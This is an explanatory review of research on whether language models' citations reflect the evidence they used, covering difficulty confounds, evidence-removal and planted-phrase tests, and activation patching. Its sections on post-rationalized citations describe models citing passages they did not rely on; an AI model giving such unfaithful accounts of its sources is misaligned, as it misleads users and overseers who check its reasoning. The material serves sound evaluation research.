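Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy questions right and cites complete evidence for 90% of them. On the hard questions, it gets 40% right and cites complete evidence for 30%. Within each group, an answer is equally likely to be right with or without complete evidence, which gives these counts:

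| | Complete evidence, right | Complete evidence, wrong | Incomplete evidence, right | Incomplete evidence, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 12 | 18 | 28 | 42 |
| All | 93 | 27 | 37 | 43 |

Over all 200 questions, the model is right 77.5% of the time with complete evidence (93 of 120) and 46.25% without it (37 of 80). The correlation is:

(0.465 − 0.65 × 0.60) / √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.32

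That correlation is more than twice the one for Chen and Li's verifiers or for DeepSeek V3.2 on trial reports, and all of it comes from the difference between the two groups. With groups of equal size, the covariance is half the gap in accuracy times half the gap in complete evidence, or 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which equals the numerator above.

A reviewer could still use this correlation. Rechecking the 80 answers with incomplete evidence would find 43 of the 70 errors, while rechecking 80 answers at random would find about 28. A reviewer who could tell hard questions from easy ones would do better by rechecking 80 answers to hard questions, which would find about 48 errors. Looking at the citations as well would add nothing. For a developer, the correlation is misleading, because training this model to cite complete evidence wouldn't correct any answers.

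Stratifying means measuring the association separately at each level of difficulty. In this example, it gives a correlation of zero in both groups, but that result depends on accurate difficulty labels. If the evaluator mislabels 20 questions in each group, the correlation is about 0.29 among the questions labelled easy and 0.19 among those labelled hard, although the evidence still has no effect. A correlation that remains after stratifying by rough difficulty labels may therefore still come from difficulty.

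### Several answers to one question

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the need for difficulty labels. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for reasoning traces, the working text some models write before they answer. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition maths questions and 198 science questions. They measured each trace's length, the share of it that checked or restated earlier work, and the share of its steps in abandoned lines of reasoning.

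A correlation between trace length and accuracy could reflect difficulty, since hard questions may take longer and also produce more errors. Feng and colleagues therefore subtracted each question's average from the scores of its traces, did the same for correctness, and correlated what was left. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because those offer no comparison between right and wrong attempts.

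The same procedure would work for citations. Suppose a model answers each of two questions three times, with these evidence F1 scores:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The right answers have an average F1 of 0.63 and the wrong ones 0.47. But the average is 0.8 for the easy question and 0.3 for the hard one, and if we subtract each question's average from the F1 of its answers, right and wrong answers both average zero. The right answers averaged higher because more of them came from the easy question.

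The correlations for reasoning traces persisted among answers to the same question. Correct answers tended to have shorter traces for most models, and a smaller share of abandoned steps for all ten. Feng and colleagues also repeated the analysis within human-assigned difficulty levels and found the most consistent correlations on the harder maths questions. A real association can therefore remain after controlling for difficulty, but there is no way to know in advance whether one will for citations.

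Even this comparison can't rule out causes that vary between attempts. For example, a model might misread a question early in one run and then give both a wrong answer and a wrong citation. Feng and colleagues ran two further tests that they describe as causal. In one, they generated 64 answers per question and kept the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by roughly 5 to 13% over choosing at random. Because the test selects among finished answers, it shows that the share of abandoned steps predicts accuracy, but an early misreading could still cause both the abandoned steps and the wrong answer.

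The other test is more convincing because the researchers changed the thing whose effect they wanted to know about. They took traces that had led to wrong answers, deleted an abandoned line of reasoning and let the model continue from there. When they deleted the last such line, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% when they left it in. The equivalent test for evidence is to change what the model receives.

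### Strong and weak models

Comparisons across models have a similar problem, except that the confounder is general ability instead of difficulty. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 235 questions about figures in scientific papers. Each question had an expert-checked list of the facts that its answer depends on. Evidence coverage is the share of those facts that the model's response states, so it measures the content of the response, not its citations.

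Across the eight models, average coverage and accuracy correlate at about 0.68. A model that reads figures well may also reason well, because its developers trained it on more data or with better methods. If general ability correlated at 0.8 with each score, the two scores would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if nothing else connected them. With only eight models, a conventional 95% interval around 0.68 also runs from about −0.05 to 0.94.

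The individual models also rank differently on coverage and accuracy. MiniMax-M3 had the highest coverage, at 61.5%, but was fifth in accuracy, at 45.5%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 67.7%, with coverage of 58.5%.

Li and colleagues compared responses with coverage below 0.2 to responses with coverage of at least 0.8. Pooled over all models, accuracy was 25.1% in the low group and 62.6% in the high group, a gap of 37.5 points. Comparing responses within each model removes differences in ability between models. Every model still had a gap, and the average was 35.4 points, so differences in ability explain very little of the pooled gap. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap, with accuracy of 51.1% at low coverage and 73.3% at high coverage.

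Difficulty might explain much more, and Li and colleagues didn't separate these responses by difficulty. GPT-5.5 answered 88% of the easy and medium questions correctly and 30% of the hard ones. If hard questions accounted for 30 of its 47 low-coverage responses and 22 of its 90 high-coverage ones, its accuracy would be about 51% with low coverage and 73% with high coverage, even if coverage made no difference. Nobody outside the project can check those shares, but they are plausible, since GPT-5.5's average coverage was 50% on hard questions and 63% on the others. The researchers have the data to settle this because they assigned every question to a difficulty level before comparing the models.

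### Why a real association can look weak

A low correlation is no more conclusive than a high one, because a model may reach the right answer without using the evidence. FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark with a strict joint score, is a well-known case. Its 185,445 claims came from altered Wikipedia sentences (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*), and alterations can leave traces in the wording. If writers tended to make false claims by inserting "not", for instance, a program could learn to label such claims as refuted without looking at any evidence.

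*FEVEROUS* (2021) reports that a model given only the claim, without evidence, labelled about 62% of FEVER claims correctly, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common label. On the newer FEVEROUS benchmark, where claims were checked during collection for cues that give away the label, a claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

Cues like these weaken the association between evidence and accuracy, as does prior knowledge. Suppose a model that relies on the evidence is right on 90% of claims when the evidence is complete and 50% when it isn't, a gap of 40 points. If the model instead labels half of all claims from their wording, with 62% accuracy, its accuracy becomes 76% with complete evidence and 56% with incomplete evidence, and the gap shrinks to 20 points.

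Evaluators can estimate how common this is by asking the same questions without the evidence. When Li and colleagues gave their models only the figure captions, pooled accuracy was 38.7%, not much below the 46.1% with the figures themselves. One model, Intern-S2, was 9.8 points more accurate with captions alone. Captions contain some of the evidence, so this test is looser than FEVER's. But the result suggests that a good share of the right answers didn't depend on reading the figures, and there is little reason to expect accuracy to follow coverage in those cases.

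Mistakes in the gold evidence also make the association look weaker. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) acknowledges that FEVER's annotators often marked incomplete evidence, and the organisers added passages to the test set after competing systems had found them. If the earlier model with the 40-point gap cites complete evidence for 60 of 100 claims, but an incomplete answer key causes the evaluator to score a third of those 60 as incomplete, the measured gap falls to 27 points.

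### Right answers with incomplete citations

A model can also rely on several documents and cite only some of them. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, in which the answer is wrong. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document has not cited all the evidence its answer depends on.

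Their benchmark, CiteControl, combines four data sets with known answers and known evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. They tested ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and published evidence recall for all answers and for the right answers alone. Together with the share of right answers, those figures also determine recall for the wrong answers. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model:

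| Data set | What the answer requires | Right answers | Recall when right | Recall when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | One document that contains the answer word for word | 70.6% | 99.8% | 90% |
| BoolQ | One document, for a yes/no question | 80.4% | 99.7% | 99% |
| MuSiQue | Two to four linked documents | 33.5% | 73.8% | 53% |
| NeoQA | Linked or combined news articles | 47.9% | 74.6% | 64% |

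On BoolQ, the model found the right document almost every time but still got a fifth of the questions wrong. The evidence score's association with accuracy is close to zero because the score hardly varies, so the weak association is not evidence that the document is unimportant.

MuSiQue has the widest gap, 21 points, but even when models answered its questions correctly, they cited only about three-quarters of the gold documents. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and often left out the documents needed for earlier reasoning steps.

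In the coup example, citations that leave out the first document could accurately reflect what the model used, since many models learn during training that Kinshasa is the capital and don't need a document for that fact. This explanation is less convincing for NeoQA, because its news articles are synthetic and a model is unlikely to have learned their contents beforehand. Recall for right answers was less than one point higher on NeoQA than on MuSiQue, so the model probably used some documents without citing them.

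CiteControl also gives a reason to doubt that one general ability explains both scores. Qwen3-1.7B answered more questions correctly than the larger Qwen3-4B on three of the four data sets. On NeoQA, the smaller model was right 42% of the time and the larger one 21%. Yet when they were right, the smaller model cited 38% of the gold documents and the larger one 76%, so a correlation computed from these two models alone would be negative.

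### Supplying the evidence

Researchers can rule out difficulty and ability as explanations by giving the same model the same question with and without help finding the evidence, as several studies already described did. Elbakian and Carton saw accuracy rise on most data sets when they pointed out the gold evidence, and the models tested in CiteVQA improved when they received only the gold pages. However, Huang and colleagues saw a small drop when they supplied only the gold sentences from trial reports.

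In one of the larger experiments of this kind, Li and colleagues repeated all 235 questions with each of the eight models, adding the experts' written statements of what the figures show. Pooled accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.5%. Of the 1,014 answers that had been wrong, 597 became right, and 82 of the 866 right answers became wrong. Some answers would have changed in a second attempt anyway, but chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction.

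Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on easy questions, 27.2 on medium ones and 44.1 on hard ones. Easy questions had little room for improvement, since the models already answered 87% of them correctly. On hard questions, accuracy was still only 55% with every annotated fact in the prompt, so many errors had causes other than missing evidence.

However, the hints did more than provide access, since the figures were in the prompt in both conditions. The expert who wrote a hint had already selected the relevant part of a figure and read it for the model, and the experiment can't separate the value of these two kinds of help.

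Giving the models a tool to crop and enlarge parts of the figures helped much less. It corrected 260 wrong answers but made 175 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 4.5 points. With the tool, Intern-S2's accuracy rose by 7.2 points, but its coverage fell by 9.2, meaning it stated less of the evidence for its answers.

Among wrong answers with low coverage, the tool corrected 20% when the model's crops missed every region the experts had marked and 39% when they matched at least four. The questions in these two groups differ, because the model chose its own crops and only questions with at least four marked regions could enter the second group. The higher correction rate therefore may not mean that more evidence produces more improvement.

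Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, included a control that the experiment with hints lacks. Their system selects paragraphs one at a time and then answers from them. For 1,248 of its 6,000 answers, the system had missed at least one gold paragraph and its answer did not exactly match the reference. When they added the missing paragraphs and had the model answer again, 26.84% of the new answers matched, compared with 1.36% when it answered again from the original paragraphs. A second attempt therefore accounts for very little of the improvement.

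Their results also include a case where the method with slightly better citations gave much worse answers. They compared their system with Reflexion, in which the model writes itself feedback after a wrong answer and repeats the search. With GPT-4.1 Mini on one set of multi-step questions, their system scored 74.9 for its answers and Reflexion scored 59.0. For agreement with the gold evidence, their system scored 72.7 and Reflexion scored 75.0.

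### Documents, pages and crops

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of a paper surrounds the evidence. The benchmark has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers. Annotators drew boxes around every self-contained paragraph, table and figure before anyone wrote a question, so the boxes were not fitted to particular answers. Experts then wrote the questions and recorded which boxes each answer needs. Each model answered from the whole paper, from the pages containing the evidence, or from the needed boxes alone.

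| Model | Whole paper | Gold pages | Gold regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4% | 81.4% | 85.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.3% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 38.2% | 69.9% | 75.4% |

All twelve models improved at both steps, and most of the improvement came from narrowing the paper to the right pages. Even when given the exact regions, GPT-5.2 got 15% of the questions wrong, so it sometimes misread or misinterpreted the evidence it had.

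The whole paper contains the evidence, so these gains come from removing everything else. That makes the evidence easier to find but also makes the input much shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 9.3% suggests that it could barely process a full set of page images, whatever the question. A fairer comparison would keep the input the same length, for example by adding irrelevant pages to the gold ones.

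In a separate test, the models received the gold pages and drew boxes around the evidence. One fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, then answered using only what was inside the boxes. Across the twelve models, the published averages for box overlap and for the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B's answers correlate at about 0.97. The same overlap averages correlate at only 0.03 with the models' own accuracy on whole papers.

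Box quality predicted accuracy very well when the answering model had to use the boxes, but hardly at all when it answered from the whole paper. This makes sense because in the test with the fixed model, the boxes determined which parts of the paper the answering model received, so a badly placed box removed the evidence. A model that answers from the whole paper can read the right table and still give the wrong coordinates for it. Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy on whole papers, 68.0%, but an average overlap of just 7%. The two sets of scores come from different inputs, which would also lower the second correlation somewhat.

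Most systems that cite evidence work like the second arrangement, because the model has the whole document and writes its citations alongside the answer. The interventions give good reason to believe that such a model answers better when it has access to the right evidence, but they don't show that its citations identify the evidence it used. The researchers controlled the input, while citations are part of the output, and Li and colleagues didn't score citations. Average results also don't explain individual answers. In their experiment, 784 answers were right both with and without the hints, and comparing the two conditions doesn't show what those answers depended on.

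Suppose a model answers "no" to a question about the trial report when sentences 3, 7 and 8 are missing and "yes" when they are included. The answer depends on at least one of those sentences. But the experiment would come out the same whether the model cited sentences 3 and 7 or sentence 5, which is about the identical tablets.

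## Testing whether the model used what it cited

To learn whether an answer depends on the cited sentences, a researcher has to change those sentences and see what happens to the answer. The researcher compares the result with the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong, because a model can rely on evidence and still make a mistake. Some tests require only editing the prompt and running the model again. Others require the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the most detailed require access to the numbers inside the model.

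### Removing the cited passages

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores based on removal. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer after receiving the whole document x, and let r be the passages it cited:

- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r). A high score means that the answer became much less likely without the cited passages.
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone). A low score means that the cited passages were enough by themselves to make the answer about as likely as before.

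Take the trial report again, where the model answers that the investigators concealed the allocation and cites sentences 3 and 8. Suppose the model relies on two facts, the sealed envelopes (sentence 3) and the independent pharmacist (sentence 7 or 8). These invented probabilities show what removal might reveal:

| Sentences removed | Probability of "yes" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
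| 7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 3, 7 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The model's citations score 0.13 on comprehensiveness. If sentences 3 and 8 alone also give a probability of 0.95, their sufficiency score is 0, the best possible.

Sentences 7 and 8 contain the same fact, so a researcher who removed one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that the answer depended on that fact. To avoid this error, a researcher can remove all copies of a fact together, which requires a list like the one Yuan and colleagues compiled for scoring citations.

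Even then, the test can't show whether the model used both copies, sentences 7 and 8, or used sentence 7 alone and relied on sentence 8 only when sentence 7 was missing. The probabilities in the table would be the same, but in the second case the model would have cited sentence 8 without using it for the answer.

Prior knowledge can hide a model's use of evidence in the same way. Suppose a second model learned in training that most trials conceal allocation, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 even without sentences 3, 7 and 8. With them, the probability is 0.998. Removing the sentences therefore lowers it by less than 0.05, although they may affect this model's computation as much as the first model's. Its sufficiency scores are also misleading, because "yes" is already so likely that sentence 6, about lung function, would score almost as well as the real evidence.

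### Fitting a model to many removals

The effect of the evidence on these two models is easier to compare in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.82 becomes about 1.5, 0.95 about 3 and 0.998 about 6. The evidence adds about 3 to each model's log-odds. Log-odds are better for judging whether the evidence affected the model, and probabilities are better for judging whether the answer would have been different without it.

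Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use log-odds to estimate the effect of every sentence at once:

1. Make random versions of the document, in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out.
2. For each version, compute the probability of the model's original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

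They fit the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. LASSO suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. The method can also score a single statement within a longer response.

In that example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, so a linear formula works well. The effects of sentences 7 and 8 of the trial report don't add up in this way, which leaves open what the method would do with them.

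Removing sentence 7 has no effect in the half of the versions that contain sentence 8, and lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in the other half. The average effect is 0.75, so sentences 7 and 8 each get a score of 0.75, while sentence 3 gets 1.5. LASSO's penalty would make all three scores slightly smaller. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as approximating the scores from removing one sentence at a time, but here those scores would be 0 for both copies. ContextCite's scores are more useful in this case because they show that the shared fact matters, but they don't show which copy the model used when both were present.

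Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a removal test can identify a sentence the model misread, while a search for support may find nothing. They also report that a model was much better at checking whether its statement was correct when it was given the sentences the statement depended on. Testing which sentences a model used can therefore help find wrong answers, even when the model's own citations don't.

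### When only the text is available

Some systems return text but no probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, faced this problem with a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, because the software they ran it on didn't report probabilities. Their system retrieves ten documents for each question and keeps three scores apart:

- Answer: whether the answer matches the reference.
- Citation: the F1 between the titles of the cited documents and the titles of the gold documents.
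- Influence: how much the output changes when the system removes a document and the model answers again.

The influence score for a document is:

0.8 × (1 − word overlap between the two answers) + 0.2 × (1 − overlap between the two sets of citations)

Both overlaps are Jaccard scores, so influence ranges from 0 to 1. On 7,405 questions, the answer score was 53.5% and the average citation score was 71.6%. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for this large evaluation because it needs eleven model runs per question, so the results don't show whether the model used what it cited.

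The paper reports influence for one worked example, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two gold documents. The paper labels one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and it labels seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

Those labels are misleading. The threshold for "influential" is at least the median score of the ten documents, so a document can fall below it just because the others score higher. The average influence in this example was 0.97 and no document can score above 1, so even the lowest-scoring one must have scored at least 0.65. Removing the supposedly hallucinated citation therefore changed most of the output.

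Faizan and Alharthi suggest that documents about other American film-makers reinforced the answer. An average of 0.97 could also mean that almost any change to the prompt makes this small model reword its output. To check, one could reorder the ten documents, or swap one irrelevant document for another, and see how much the output changes.

Comparing the texts a model writes with and without a document can also miss the document's influence, as Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge. If removing the document lowers the probability of the model's chosen word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still writes the same word, and the comparison finds no effect. A low influence score therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored the document.

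### The objection that removal creates unnatural inputs

A drop in probability after removal could come from the document becoming less coherent rather than from the lost information. In the trial report, removing sentence 3 leaves "the envelopes" in sentence 7 unintroduced, and removing sentence 7 leaves "in other words" in sentence 8 with nothing to refer to. Language models learn mostly from coherent text, so a damaged document might make them less confident regardless of what information it lost. The random versions in ContextCite are especially damaged because each lacks about half its sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a placeholder could replace the missing text, though a document full of placeholders is also unusual.

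This objection is serious when removal changes the answer, but much weaker when it doesn't. If the model stays just as confident without its cited evidence, the damage from removing that evidence can't have had much effect either. The main explanations to rule out are then redundancy and prior knowledge.

A control deletes other sentences that leave similar gaps. If deleting the cited sentences, 3 and 8, lowers the probability by 0.13 but deleting other pairs lowers it by 0.12 on average, the 0.13 drop is weak evidence that the model used its citations.

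Editing the evidence is usually better than deleting it. A researcher could change the pharmacist in sentences 7 and 8 to the nurse who enrolled the participants. The report would still read naturally, but the nurse could now open the envelopes early, so the answer should change. If the model still answered "yes" and cited the same sentences, its answer would not depend on this detail.

Wallat and colleagues state a similar condition for faithful citations. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change either its statement or how it reaches that statement. The second possibility makes the test hard to interpret, because a model could give the same answer from a different source without any sign of this in the text. Edits to well-known facts also make the test harder to interpret. A model that receives "The capital of Germany is Bonn" may answer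 "Berlin" because the document conflicts with its training, even if it would have relied on an accurate document.

### Planting words in another document

Researchers can also add words that shouldn't attract a citation, instead of removing evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* to look for post-rationalization. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine.

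1. The model received a question and five passages from Wikipedia, and wrote an answer with citations. For example, it answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of another passage. These phrases were short, with a median length of four tokens.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
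4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer and the model now cited the altered passage for it, the researchers counted the citation as post-rationalized.

In the *Rocky* example, the altered passage was about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited it along with the two original passages. The results depended heavily on where the researchers planted the phrase:

| Altered passage | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered passage |
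|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations comes from tests with planted phrases, not from the model's ordinary citations. In 702 tests, the researchers planted a phrase in a relevant passage that the model had not cited. The phrase reappeared in 476 of these tests, and the researchers counted 273 of those as unfaithful. That is 57% of the 476 tests, or 39% of all 702.

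Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to answer the question. For the 273 citations behind the 57%, they gave the model only the altered passage, and it produced the original phrase 57 times. When it had all the passages it had originally cited, it produced the phrase 111 times. Most altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the answer. But 111 of 273 is also low, which suggests the model's wording changes easily when its sources change.

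The experiment is good evidence that a model can cite a passage because its words match the claim, even when the passage doesn't establish it. It is weaker evidence about the post-rationalization that is hardest to detect, where the cited document fully supports an answer the model already knew. The planted citations usually don't support the claim, so a careful check would catch many of them. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations could still be faithful. Concluding otherwise requires assuming that the model chose them by matching words too.

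### The 2026 reproduction

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters from one of the model's sentences, inserted them into a passage other than the one it cited, and checked whether the sentence's citation moved.

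The control is the same set of passages without the planted words. Subtracting its citation rate from the rate with planted words gives the share of citations that the planting caused:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage with the planted words) − P(model cites it without them)

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks its most likely next word. For passages from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2%.

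The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On one of the data sets, Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%). It had cited the same passage in all 69 cases without the planted words, so the 84% doesn't show widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the count was 9 of 69 cases, against none in the control.

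Their main results concern relevant, uncited passages. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage, for the original model and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Data set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
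| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but adding QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, brings the rate to about one in eight (145 of 1,123). As in the original experiment, these are citations that moved after someone planted words, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

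Khan and Bhuyan point out another explanation for the results: the altered passage does contain some of the sentence's words, so the model might be clumsily trying to follow the instruction to answer from the passages when it cites that one. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation was reasonable. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where position alone might make them more noticeable.

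### Why 57% became one in seven

Some of the difference arises because the original experiment counted only the tests in which the phrase reappeared. Without that filter, its rate is 39%, still well above 14%. The control doesn't explain any of the difference, because it subtracts nothing from the rate for relevant, uncited passages.

The number of citations allowed probably matters more. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement and cited about three of the five on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others. The Qwen model could cite only one, so it had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage.

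The studies also planted different words. Wallat and colleagues copied the phrase that the model had attached a citation to, which was often the answer itself. Khan and Bhuyan selected four words by length, so these might not include the answer. The models also differ in size and training. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes or conclude that the smaller model cites more faithfully.

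### Training for correct answers

The three search agents can be used to test whether training a model to be accurate also improves its citations. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A program set the reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three was rewarded for citing the passage it had used.

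None of the agents had a clearly lower rate than the original model on any data set. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but they could have missed a smaller one, such as a fall from 14% to 10%.

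This is expected, because an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the agent to change how it cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty whenever planted words move a citation. That might work, but a model could learn to ignore words at the end of a passage without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

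The test doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general leaves citations unchanged. The agents learned to search over several steps, but in this test they received five fixed passages and had to use an unfamiliar format. Search-R1's answer was "I don't know" for 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The test also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

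### Inside the model

All the tests so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss instead looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They asked it simple factual questions, each once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

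They used a method called activation patching. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Patching copies some activations from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The outcome here was how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The effect of a patch is:

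(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

If the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so the patch restored half the difference.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most informative places. The question is identical in both runs, but the activations at this word differ because the model has processed a document mentioning Uganda in only one of them. Copying these activations between runs was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as having appeared in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites.

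Many components contribute to that decision. Disrupting just one in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring just one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The activations at the answer's own words, such as "Kampala", were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss had expected those activations to rank among the most important if citing depended on how the model had built its answer.

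They then strengthened the components they had found by 20%, which recovered more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. This model's citations can therefore change while its answers stay largely the same, which is good evidence that a citation isn't an automatic by-product of using a document.

The conclusion that models rely on shallow cues when citing is less certain. In these tests, the relevant document names the same entity as the question and contains the answer, while the irrelevant one does neither, so a model that matched names would behave the same way as one that looked for the answer. Testing models on documents that mention Uganda but not its capital would help tell the two apart. Matching names could also be part of using a document properly, since a model has to find the sentence about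 Uganda before it can take the capital from it. The planting experiments do include passages that share words with an answer without establishing it, and their results fit the shallow-cue explanation, but they involved other models.

Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell whether a given answer came from the document. They studied only this model, mostly with single documents and sentences built from a template. When they applied the same changes to questions that require several documents, the share of outputs citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that the components play some role outside the simple cases, but the model still almost always failed to cite the right set of documents.

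### Citing during or after the answer

When it matters whether a model used the sources it cites, citing while answering is better than searching for sources afterward, because a later search can't have influenced the answer. But this isn't a strong reason to trust any particular citation, since all the planting experiments tested models that are supposed to cite as they answer.

In the 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues, people judged citations added after the answer was written to be better supported on average, but the study didn't measure whether the models used the sources they cited. The fairest comparison in their results is between the two methods that add a search to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Overlap is the F1 score against the reference citations, and coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response.

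| Data set | Overlap, during | Overlap, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Adding citations after the answer gave higher coverage on every data set, while citing during the answer gave higher overlap on three of the four. Neither result helps determine which citations reflect the sources the model used. On REASONS, a set of sentences from scientific papers, the model only had to rewrite an existing sentence with a citation. On FEVER, the claim also existed in advance, so neither data set required a new answer that a source could influence.

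The methods can also be harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Command R+ counts as a model that cites while answering, but in the planting experiment it writes an answer without citations and then a second version with them. The citations could easily have been added to a finished answer. Conversely, Saxena and colleagues describe adding citations to a draft, but in the prompt they published for doing this without a search, they ask for the answer and its citations in a single reply. To infer from the method whether a model used what it cited, a reader therefore has to know what the system did at each step.

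A direct comparison would have one model answer from the same documents under two conditions, citing passages as it writes in one and after it finishes in the other, and then remove the cited passages. If citations written during the answer better identify what the model used, removing the passages they cite should lower the answer's probability more than removing those cited afterwards. Removing passages cited afterwards might also lower it, because the model could have drawn on them while writing its draft.

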